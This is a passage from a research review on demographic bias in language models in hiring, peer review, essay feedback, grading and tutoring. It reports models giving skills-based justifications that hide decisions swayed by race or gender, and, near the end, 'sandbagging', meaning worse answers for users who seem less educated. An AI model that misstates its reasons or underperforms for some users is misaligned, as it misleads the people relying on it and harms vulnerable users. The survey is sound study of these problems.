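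The researchers then added details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture taken from its careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash became six to nine percentage points more likely to interview Black applicants than White applicants with the same résumé. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The largest gaps across all the tests were about 12 points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White ones or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

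Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either in these cases. It gave justifications based on skills and experience, so a recruiter reading it would have had no reason to suspect that the name mattered.

An invitation to interview is only indirect evidence of perceived skill. A model could rate two applicants as equally able and still prefer the one from an under-represented group. But if a model is supposed to pick the best 10 percent and cites skills as the reason for its choices, the effect on applicants is the same whether or not it rated their skills differently.

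### Does post-training overcorrect?

Several research teams explain these results as overcorrection in post-training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported "reverse bias and overdebiasing" in résumé scoring. An and colleagues suggest the same cause for the higher scores they found for women. Törnberg applies the idea to hireability and argues that developers have concentrated on the discrimination that is easiest to check, which is rating the same résumé lower when it has a minority name.

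Results from a different type of model fit this explanation. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) tested models that turn résumés and job descriptions into vectors and rank them by cosine similarity. These models ranked résumés with White or male names higher in up to 85.1 percent of comparisons. They don't write judgements, so training a chatbot to give inoffensive answers has little bearing on them. But they also do a different task, and a name could change a vector for reasons unrelated to the applicant's suitability, such as how common the name is.

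In Törnberg's experiment, Black names raised ratings of hireability but lowered ratings of self-discipline, ambition and confidence. An employer who believed the lower ratings would be less keen to hire the person. This mismatch also suggests that post-training may have changed the answer to a familiar question about discrimination without changing the underlying associations.

The pattern across groups fits less well with a correction aimed at name audits. Such a correction should help Black names most, because discrimination against Black applicants is probably the best-known result of these audits. Instead, Arab names gained more than twice as much as Black names, and Hispanic names gained nothing. In An and colleagues' study, most models still scored Black men lower than White men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that penalties and rewards varied with the model, the type of résumé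 and the combination of race and gender. A general push in favour of minorities would not produce such varied results.

Tests of whether a reminder about fairness increases the effect are inconclusive. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores whether or not the job advert included an equal-opportunity statement. When Karvonen and Marks removed phrases about diversity from the company description, the gaps stayed about the same, but every prompt still warned against discrimination, so the preference could partly be a response to those warnings. Gerszberg and colleagues found that women's advantage in qualification ratings was larger when the résumé stated pronouns such as "she/her" than when only the name signalled gender. A more obvious cue may trigger more correction, but in two of the models they tested, the pay gap *against* women was also about twice as large with pronouns, so a clearer cue may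 instead strengthen every association.

Overcorrection is a plausible explanation for recent chat models' fairly consistent preference for women, but it only partly explains the results for ethnic groups. The most direct test would be to give the same résumés to one model before and after post-training, which none of these audits did.

### An author's name or a university's prestige?

Names may matter less when a model has a full piece of work to judge. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini act as a journal editor and a reviewer for ten recent scientific papers. They replaced the real authors with one of 40 invented names and one of four real universities. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and a less prestigious counterpart in the same state as each. The model gave about 400,000 responses.

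The author's university had a larger effect than gender or race. As an editor, the model scored papers from less prestigious universities 1 percent lower. It scored papers by women 0.2 percent lower than papers by men, and papers by Black authors 0.2 percent lower than papers by White authors. As a reviewer, it recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often for papers from less prestigious universities, while neither gender nor race had a significant overall effect on rejections.

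Gender mattered more in combination with the university. Women's results relative to men's were worse at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6 percent in reviewers' scores and 1.6 percentage points in rejections. Both differences remained statistically significant after the Holm correction, which is stricter than Törnberg's because it limits the chance of even one false positive. Without a correction, 40 independent tests have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

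Howell and colleagues then asked a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 54.6 percent of the men and 31.1 percent of the women. Among full-time teaching staff nationally, 53.7 percent of men and 40.8 percent of women have tenure, so the model exaggerated a real gap. It also generally gave women and ethnic minorities fewer and less influential publications.

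The comparison is imperfect because the two tasks used different models, but it fits the idea that models rely on associations mainly to fill in missing information. GPT-4.1 nano had to invent a whole career from a name, a field and a university, whereas GPT-4o mini could read the paper. The papers were also good enough to have been published in a leading journal. The author's name might matter more for weaker papers, where the decision is closer.

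### How much does a first name tell a model?

All these tests rely on a model connecting a name with the intended group and little else, but names also suggest age and social class. Törnberg's list of Black women's names includes both Shaniqua and Bessie, which probably suggest women of different generations. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had small open models choose which of two names better fitted a sentence, and found that a name's age and popularity generally influenced the choice more than its association with White people did.

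Karvonen and Marks provide some evidence that race itself can drive a gap. They recorded the internal activity of four open models reading texts about Black and White people. Subtracting each model's average activity for one group from its average for the other gave a direction in its internal numbers that corresponds to race. They did the same for gender. While each model judged résumés, they held its activity along both directions at the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5. This change should have made little difference if the names had worked only through age or popularity, though the race direction may also capture some information about class.

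Models also often fail to identify the group, or decline to. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer a user's race, using three lists of names strongly associated with racial groups. GPT-5.2 identified users with Black names as Black in only 9 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the list, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 5 to 11 percent. Post-training may discourage models from guessing someone's race even when the name affects their other answers, so these figures could understate how often models link a name to a race. But if a model fails to make that link for most names, an average over all the names will understate its reaction to the ones it recognises.

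Some of the gap for Asian names in Törnberg's audit could come from gender. A typical pair might contrast Wei with John, and a model is likely to read John as a man but may not know whether Wei is one. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked models for the gender of 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 92 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 72 percent, though the sample deliberately included many ambiguous names. Both models were also in Törnberg's audit.

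Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether different cues lead to the same conclusion. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave significant racial gaps in opposite directions. The same was true of gender. For race, an audit using a single cue would have found a gap in a different direction from the one most cues gave 32 percent of the time.

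The questions were not about ability, but Törnberg's audit found the same pattern for hireability, where Black names and AAE had opposite effects. Some of the disagreement arises because a cue can change an answer without signalling a group. One of the three models, OLMo 2 7B, never identified an AAE speaker as Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. The model was presumably reacting to the wording itself. The person asking still gets different advice, but removing the model's associations with race would probably not fix the problem.

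## Feedback, grades and explanations for students

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) cites a US survey in which one in four teachers already used generative AI to assess students' work. Stereotypes could lead a model to give the same essay different marks, or suggest different improvements, depending on who wrote it. They could also lead it to assume a student's level before seeing any of their work, and explain a topic more simply to some students than to others.

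### Different advice for the same essay

For *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to act as an English teacher and comment on passages in each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is natural.

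They then repeated the request with one extra sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White." The 12 sentences used covered race, gender, achievement, motivation, learning disabilities and learning English as a new language. Including the version with no description, each model commented on each essay 13 times, for a total of about 31,000 sets of comments.

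To find out what changed, Tan and colleagues compared word counts with the same log-odds method that other researchers used on the stories about geniuses. A word counted as distinctive if it occurred at least 30 times and its z-score was above 1.96 or below −1.96. The researchers removed words about the essay topics, kept words that were significant in more than one model, and listed the top 20 for each description. These are some of them, compared with White students in the first three rows and with male students in the last:

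| Student's description | Words used more | Words used less |
|---|---|---|
| Black | "great", "excellent", "powerful", "systemic" | "evidence", "claim", "unclear", "grammar" |
| Hispanic | "cultural", "family", "English", "vocabulary" | "evidence", "claim", "counterargument", "reasoning" |
| Asian | "culture", "respect", "academic", "mindful" | "evidence", "counterargument", "vague", "confusing" |
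| Female | "love", "empathy", "wonderful", "feel" | "claim", "data", "detail", "explain" |

In its feedback, GPT-3.5 Turbo told a female student that community service could benefit "girls like us". GPT-4o told an Asian student to capitalise "I" to show self-respect, and suggested "family responsibilities" to a Hispanic student as an example of what else pupils might have to do. White students more often got advice to add evidence and avoid the first person.

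Tan and colleagues conclude that the models treated Black, Hispanic and Asian students as if they all had limited English. Their word lists support this best for Hispanic students, where the pattern resembles the stories in which a struggling student named Maria had just arrived from Mexico. The lists don't support it for Black students, because feedback to them used "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" less often than feedback to White students.

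### Praise in place of criticism

Two of these patterns have names in research on human teachers. Positive feedback bias is a tendency to praise minority students too much, and feedback withholding bias is a tendency to leave out substantive criticism, which some teachers do for fear of appearing racist. Tan and colleagues report both in the models' comments to Black, Hispanic, Asian and female students.

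More praise can hurt students if it replaces useful criticism. Suppose two students hand in the same weakly argued essay. One reads that the second paragraph needs evidence, and the other reads that the personal story is powerful. Only the first student learns how to write a better essay. The other may also conclude, perhaps correctly, that the teacher expects nothing better. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

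Praise alone is not a sign of low expectations. When the prompt said that a student exceeded academic standards, the models also used "great", "excellent" and "compelling" more often, but together with words such as "strengthen", "expanding" and "nuanced". For Black students, the models used more praise but fewer words about evidence and claims.

To measure the size of the change, Tan and colleagues calculated what share of the words in the feedback came from each list of 20, ignoring very common words and words about the topic:

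| List of 20 words | Share with no description | Change with this description | Change with the comparison description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 points | +0.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 points | +0.3 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 points | +0.3 (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 points | −0.4 (male) |
| English learner | 4.9% | +3.8 points | none tested |

The share of words from the "Black" list nearly tripled, but only to about 3 percent. The researchers had picked these words because they were more common with that description, then counted them in the same feedback, so an increase was certain and its size is probably somewhat exaggerated. The lists for race and gender also depended on the topic, since those for the two essay questions shared only 24 to 38 percent of their top words.

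The study counted words and did not rate how useful each comment was. Teachers could rate the comments without knowing which description the model had received, which would show more directly whether some students got worse advice.

The differences were also generally smaller, less consistent and often noisy when the prompt gave a more realistic cue, only a name such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily. Black names still increased the use of words from the "Black" list. A teacher who pastes in an essay with a name at the top can therefore expect milder differences than those in the table, although software that draws on a school's records could give the model much more information than a name.

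### Swapping "he" and "she" in essays

Du and colleagues looked for a subtler effect of gender. They chose 600 real essays that contained gendered words, such as "father" or "she". Using a list of 192 word pairs, they changed male words to female ones in 300 essays and did the reverse in the other 300. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote feedback on both versions of each essay. The researchers turned each piece of feedback into a vector and measured the distance between the vectors for the two versions.

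In all six models, changing male words to female ones altered the feedback more than the reverse change did. When the prompt stated the author's gender instead, only the GPT and Llama models' feedback changed. Du and colleagues also read some of the feedback and found that it gave students more autonomy when the cues were male and was more controlling when they were female.

The swapped words mostly describe people in the essay, who may not share the author's gender. One essay topic was a friend who dreams of becoming a cowboy. If the swap changes "cowboy" to "cowgirl", sensible feedback will mention a cowgirl, and its vector will change. The distances therefore show that the feedback changed, but not that it got worse. The two directions of the swap also used different essays, so the asymmetry could partly come from what those essays were about.

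### Different marks for the same work

Human markers are not an unbiased standard. Quinn (2022) found that teachers were more likely to rate a piece of writing as at or above grade level when they thought the child who wrote it was White rather than Black. When the teachers used a rubric with specific criteria, the grades were essentially the same for both. Measures of the teachers' implicit and explicit racial attitudes were unrelated to the gap, another case in which associations did not predict behaviour.

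In 2023 Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac had ChatGPT score identical student writing with different descriptions of the student. *BAIS* (Mishra, 2023) reports that stating the student's race raised the scores compared with a control prompt, but the scores for "Black" and "White" did not differ significantly. School and income did affect the scores. ChatGPT gave lower scores to a student from an "inner-city public school" than to one from an "elite private school", according to New Mexico State University's page *AI in education*.

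Warr and her co-authors interpret this as implicit racial bias, because Americans associate inner-city schools with Black neighbourhoods. But "inner-city" also suggests poverty and low average results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of race from that of class. The lower score is unfair either way, since the school's name does not change the writing.

A later experiment shows how hard it is to find a clean cue for race. Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *Gen AI is Racist. Period*, gave five models a short passage about preparing to study, in which the student listens to either rap or classical music. Each model scored each version 50 times. After readers objected that people associate classical music with intelligence whoever listens to it, Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024), in *Racist or just biased?*, repeated the test with country music, which Americans associate with White listeners.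 These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | Classical | Rap, first test | Country | Rap, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Opus | 81.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| Gemini | 81.4 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

All five models scored the classical music passage higher than the rap passage, although only GPT-4 Turbo's difference was statistically significant. Three models scored rap higher than country music, and two scored it lower. If the models were penalising rap because of its link with Black people, country should have scored higher than rap, so the prestige of classical music is a better explanation. GPT-4o's average for the rap passage rose by 1.6 points between the two tests, more than its original gap between classical and rap.

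Warr's 2025 slides, *GenAI and Equity*, contain a similar example in maths. The same calculations received an average score of 97.23 when the question described a mother buying organic quinoa at Whole Foods, and 95.82 when she bought rice at Dollar General. Both packets cost $8.99, which is an odd price for rice at a discount shop, so a model could have given the lower scores because the question was unrealistic.

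*Autoscoring Anticlimax* includes a demonstration in which ChatGPT scored a third-grade essay higher for a "White" student than for a "Black" one, but it used only one essay. Studies with many essays have mixed results. In *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 teenagers. Adding the students' demographic details raised scores by about 2.2 points out of 100, while adding a rubric lowered them by about 3. The study suggests that newer models inflate the scores of marginalised students to seem fair. Its results for race don't fit this explanation well, because White students gained a significant 1.7 points and Black students had no significant gain.

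Other researchers have compared models with human markers on real essays, without telling the models who wrote them. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o score about 5,200 essays from 1 to 6. Boys' and girls' scores differed by only 0.08 standard deviations. Black students scored 0.71 standard deviations below Asian students, but human markers also gave them lower scores, so the gap may reflect differences in the essays or a bias that people and the model share.

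GPT-4o's average score for Asian students was close to the average from human raters. But researchers at the testing organisation ETS compared AI and human scores on more than 13,000 essays and found that the model behind ChatGPT penalised Asian American students more than any other group, according to another article in The Hechinger Report. The two results are hard to reconcile, and they come from different essays and prompts.

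### Marks for writing style

An essay without a name or label still shows how the student writes. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer in three ways (with grammar errors, in informal language and with non-native phrasing), producing 180 altered answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

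| Change to the essay | Llama: points lost (effect size) | Qwen: points lost (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |

An effect size of 4.25 is very large. It implies that the penalty varied by only about 0.45 points from essay to essay (1.90 ÷ 4.25), so Llama took about two points off nearly every informal essay.

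In maths and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant: Qwen marked maths answers with non-native phrasing 0.4 points lower. With 12 tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. Equations are easier than arguments to judge separately from how they are written. The maths result offers only limited reassurance, though, because both models gave nearly every maths answer close to full marks.

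Rewriting an essay in slang can also weaken its argument. Jadhav and colleagues intended to keep the content the same, but they had human scores for each question rather than each version, so they did not check this independently. The experiment shows a penalty for style rather than ethnicity, but that penalty would still lower marks for any group of students who write informally or learned English later, including some speakers of African American English.

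### Explanations pitched at an assumed level

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, gave models only a description of each student, whereas the models in the studies of feedback and marks could read the student's work. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They created 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States, combining details such as income, gender, disability, college and either caste or race.

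In one task, the model chose one of five maths problems, from easy to hard, to suit the student. In the other, it explained a set maths or science problem, and the researchers calculated the school grade at which someone could read the explanation. They averaged three formulas, including Flesch–Kincaid:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

These are some of the differences, in standard deviations:

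| Profile with the harder material | Profile with the easier material | Model | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, India (choosing a level) | Low income | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.81 |
| High income, US | Low income | GPT-4o mini | 0.30 |
| Not disabled, US | Disabled | GPT-4o mini | 0.38 |
| Ivy League college | Community college | GPT-4o mini | 0.24 |
| White | "Hispanic (partial)" | GPT-4o | 0.31 |
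| No difference: General caste category | No difference: Scheduled Caste | GPT-4o mini | 0.00 |

Income had a significant effect in every model. Caste, race and gender mostly had no significant effect after correction for multiple tests, with exceptions such as the effect for Hispanic students. Students at historically Black colleges got simpler explanations than students at Ivy League colleges (0.28), but the gap for community colleges was nearly as large, so the models may have been responding to prestige more than to race.

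The 0.81 figure for income comes from a version that told the model it *was* the student, so it could partly reflect role-play. For written explanations, the income gap in the US was 0.6 of a school grade (11.2 versus 10.6). Gupta, Patil and colleagues emphasise a gap of 2.55 grades between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles, but those profiles differ in several ways.

Readability formulas are also a crude measure of difficulty. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 9.9. Splitting it into 12-word sentences lowers the grade to 6.8 without changing the science.

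One pair of explanations shows both the problem and the limits of the measure. Qwen explained the same circuit to a wealthy student at an elite Indian institute (grade 18.7) and to a poor, disabled student from a rural area (grade 8.4). The explanation for the poor student used much of its limited length on basic definitions, while the one for the wealthy student reached an answer. But the explanation for the wealthy student wrongly subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts for the capacitor. Voltages in this kind of circuit combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the capacitor's voltage is about 173 volts.

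*EduFair-Bench* (2026) tested five AI tutors by having them teach maths, physics and chemistry to the same simulated student while varying the student's stated background. First language and immigration background produced larger gaps in tutoring quality than gender or social class did. The smallest model was the most consistent, and extra training in how to teach moved the bias elsewhere without removing it.

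### The case for personalisation

One possible defence of the models is that they are following the prompt. Tan and colleagues asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and then added one fact about the student. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a helpful model would use it. Many teachers also want to consider students' cultures, and Tan and colleagues accept that adapting to a student can be better than ignoring who the student is.

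The strength of this defence depends on whether the fact about the student adds to the information the model already has. It doesn't justify different marks, because a mark is supposed to describe the work. Giving English learners more feedback on grammar is reasonable, but the essay already shows how good their English is. The student's race adds even less, and the models used it to replace comments about evidence with comments about culture. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) argues that a good teacher adapts to what they know about each student, whereas the models apply the same pattern to everyone with the same label.

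The defence is most convincing when the model hasn't seen any of the student's work, because it has to start at some level. Gupta, Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a student who went to school in Hindi may prefer plainer English. But a model can use plainer English without making the physics easier, and a low income is weak evidence of whether someone understands a circuit. A tutor could ask a question first and adjust to the answer.

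None of these experiments measured whether students learned less. Tan and colleagues used essays from an existing collection, and the writers never received the feedback. The students in *Compounding Disadvantage* and *EduFair-Bench* were invented. To measure the harm, researchers would have to give real students feedback written with and without a label and compare the essays they write afterwards.

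## What a model infers about the competence of its user

The models in the feedback experiments read a description of a student. Chatbot users also give clues about themselves through their vocabulary, the topics they raise or a remark about their job. Adapting to these clues can help, since a nurse and a patient need different explanations of the same drug. But a model that treats a user's gender or ethnicity as evidence of how much they know is applying a competence stereotype.

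A model could make that assumption without visibly changing its answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) therefore looked inside three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Each layer of a model represents every token of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. They searched these activations for a pattern that corresponds to the user's expertise.

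### A direction for expertise

They wrote one set of sentences that suggest an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another set that suggest a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They averaged the activations for each set at one layer and subtracted one average from the other:

e = average activations for expert sentences − average activations for novice sentences

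The result, e, is a direction in the model's internal numbers. To score a new prompt, they took the activations at its last token and measured how far these extend along e:

expertise score = (activations · e) ÷ length of e

The dot stands for the same sum of products as in cosine similarity. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, with an expert average of (5, 3) and a novice average of (2, −1). Then e is (3, 4), which has length 5. Three new prompts would score as follows:

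| Activations | Calculation | Expertise score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) ÷ 5 | 4.0 |
| (1, 2) | (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) ÷ 5 | 2.2 |
| (0, 5) | (0 × 3 + 5 × 4) ÷ 5 | 4.0 |

The first and third prompts have quite different activations but the same score, because the score ignores every difference at right angles to e.

To check that the score tracks expertise, Fuentes and Mueller had GPT-5 write 100 work questions for each of 20 professions, then added a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a developer." In nearly every profession, the score was higher when the user's job matched the question than when the user worked in an unrelated field. The score was also higher for adults than for children, and in two of the three models it was higher for college graduates than for people who had never attended college.

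### Steering the models

A score that rises with expertise might still have no influence on what the model writes. Fuentes and Mueller tested this by steering, which means changing the activations while the model works:

new activations = old activations + α × e

In the example above, steering the prompt at (4, 2) with α = 1 moves it to (7, 6) and raises its score from 4 to 9. With α = −1 it moves to (1, −2) and its score falls to −1.

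Steering towards "expert" raised the reading level of the answers and steering towards "novice" lowered it, by amounts that varied between professions. The reading level was the average of the Flesch–Kincaid grade and a second formula, which counts words outside a list familiar to ten-year-olds. In one example, a user who had said they were a developer asked what to include in a first pull request (a proposed change to shared code). When steered towards "novice", Llama-3-8B began by explaining what a pull request is. The answers stopped after 100 tokens, so the reading levels apply only to the beginnings of answers.

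The second test used 111 résumés for a job in information technology, each under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The models answered yes or no to whether the company should hire the candidate. These are the shares of yes answers:

| Model | Steered towards "novice" | Not steered | Steered towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
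| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction clearly affects hiring decisions, although in Gemma-2-9B only steering towards "novice" changed them. In this model's reading-level tests, Fuentes and Mueller had steered twice as hard towards "novice" as towards "expert", which could explain part of the asymmetry if they kept those settings for hiring.

The direction may not represent expertise in particular. Most of the similar directions built for other qualities, such as motivation and leadership, pointed much the same way. Steering Llama-3-8B towards "collaboration" or "adaptability" raised its hiring rate to 100 percent. The direction may therefore represent a generally favourable impression of someone, much as word vectors close to "smart" also tended to be close to "friendly". The labels can also be misleading. In both Gemma models, rejected candidates scored slightly higher than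 successful ones on a direction labelled "experience". In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates also had slightly higher expertise scores, even though steering towards expertise made the model hire more people.

### Scores by race, gender, income and education

Fuentes and Mueller then changed the remark to describe the user as, for example, a woman, Hispanic or low income. The scores differed between the models and did not follow a single familiar stereotype. Gemma-2-2B gave higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. When the remark combined race and gender, this model scored Black and Hispanic women highest, and White men considerably lower.

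The reading level of the answers barely changed with race or gender, though an appendix reports a small but consistent tendency towards more complex answers for Asian users. Income made a clearer difference. All three models gave more complex answers to high-income users, as the models in the study by Gupta, Patil and colleagues did with student profiles. This doesn't match the expertise scores in Gemma-2-9B, where low-income users had high scores but got simpler answers. Steering along the direction can change the reading level, but something else must produce the income gap in this model.

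According to the main text, adding the user's profession to the remark reduced the differences between groups. But according to a figure caption, this was true only for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and Gemma-2-9B often showed the opposite.

### How firm are the differences?

The paper's abstract states that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence the models' representation of expertise, but the caption of its main figure reads, "We do not observe significant differences between gender and race demographics." The appendices do not resolve this conflict. They describe substantial gaps for combinations of race and gender, and gaps for gender and income that vary widely between professions and models, but the accompanying text gives no significance tests for them. With 20 professions, three models and many pairs of groups, some large gaps would appear by chance.

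For hiring, the appendix has exact figures. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B without steering:

| Name on the résumé | Hired | Expertise score |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 78.4% | 67.16 |
| Black man | 78.4% | 67.01 |
| White woman | 76.6% | 67.22 |
| White man | 80.2% | 67.28 |

The largest difference in hiring, between White men and White women, is four résumés out of 111. The appendix reports no significant differences in hiring rates or expertise scores in any of the three models. The main text nevertheless concludes that the signals that influence hiring "differ across demographics", which the appendix's numbers do not support.

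Comparing these hiring rates could still miss small gaps of the size that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic job details, because each rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Comparing the answers for the same résumé under different names would be a more sensitive test.

Fuentes and Mueller show convincingly that these models contain a direction that responds to stated expertise and can change answers and hiring decisions. Their evidence that income affects answers is also good. They do not establish that the models generally treat women or ethnic minorities as less expert, and the clearest pattern they describe, in Gemma-2-9B, is the opposite.

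### Clues the user never states

Real users rarely state their race or income, so a model would usually have to infer it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether three open models do this. Their simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of which are stereotypically linked to a group. The researchers then used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact about the user from the model's activations.

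All three models made assumptions about users, especially about their gender and race, based on stereotyped topics in the conversation. In one conversation, Gemma 2 9B treated a user as a woman after he discussed clothing design, even though he had said he was male. A stereotype about ability could therefore affect users who never mentioned their gender or race, or who don't belong to the stereotyped group, though the experiment did not measure competence.

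Probe results can also overstate how detailed a model's representation of its user is. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared these probes with a classifier that used only the text of the conversations. For education, the probes scored 0.96 and the text classifier scored 0.97, and the scores were similarly close for the other three attributes. A probe can therefore succeed just because the words of the conversation can be recovered from the activations. Steering is better evidence because it shows that changing the activations changes the output.

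### Simpler replies to hedged requests

How people phrase a request can also affect the reply. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other version was direct and used few of these features. They gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

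The versions with women-associated wording generally got replies that were easier to read, used shorter words and were less formal. In a follow-up, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a man's or woman's name. These are the average school grades for GPT-4's replies:

| Document | Women's wording, woman's name | Women's wording, man's name | Men's wording, woman's name | Men's wording, man's name |
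|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 9.56 | 9.60 | 9.93 | 9.92 |
| Job application | 13.35 | 13.21 | 13.72 | 13.73 |
| Resignation letter | 11.09 | 10.85 | 11.58 | 11.33 |

The wording changed the level of emails and job applications by about 0.4 of a grade. The difference for resignation letters was not significant, probably because there were only 27 of them. The name made no significant difference. An OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), found tiny differences by name. For one type of technology question, "provides simplified explanations" described the replies to users with female-sounding names 52.1 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. A test with a few hundred prompts could easily miss an effect that small.

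A lower reading level doesn't make an email worse, and many people would prefer the plainer one. To see whether the replies also sounded less competent, Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters it had written, without showing it the original requests. It judged the writer of the reply to men's wording smarter in 28 pairs and the writer of the reply to women's wording smarter in 13, with 64 ties. For competence, the result was 25 to 11, with 67 ties. In Dunham (2026), *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, Van Koevering says that the AI chose the output for men's wording "most of the time", which is true only if the ties are left out. The results still suggest a small disadvantage for women's wording, but they come from a single test in which one model judged its own writing.

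#### Mirroring, style or gender?

The models might simply be copying the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of the prompts explained at most 34 percent of the variation in the complexity of the replies. But this figure describes variation among all the replies, not the gap between the two versions. Prompt complexity explained only 7 percent of the variation in the grade level of job applications, but a gap of 0.4 of a grade may account for even less. Copying could therefore explain much of the gap. Comparing the two versions at the same prompt complexity would test this more directly.

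Another weakness is that the versions with women's wording seemed less realistic. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their realism at 3.35, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real prompts. One version with women's wording asked for a visa letter "if it's not too much trouble". The rewritten email requests averaged nine hedges each, so they exaggerate how most women write.

The evidence that the models inferred the user's gender is weak. In the small Llama model, a probe could identify the style of the prompt 98.8 percent of the time and the gender of the sign-off name 71.7 percent of the time. Accuracy for both peaked in the same layer, which Van Koevering and Field take as a sign that the model may use style as a proxy for gender. But they also find that style and gender occupy largely separate parts of that layer's activations. A simpler possibility is that "maybe"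 and "I think" make a user seem unsure, much as the novice sentences did in Fuentes and Mueller's experiment. Nobody has checked whether hedged requests lower the expertise score. Either way, women would be affected more often if they hedge more, but men who hedge would be affected too.

### Worse answers for users with less education

A wrong answer harms the user more clearly than a plainly worded one. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models endorsed more misconceptions when the user appeared uneducated, a behavior they called "sandbagging". Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, extended the test to nationality and command of English. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama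 3 8B.

In one comparison, the biographies differed in education and country but kept the same hobbies and similar language. These are the percentages of correct answers to the science questions:

| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
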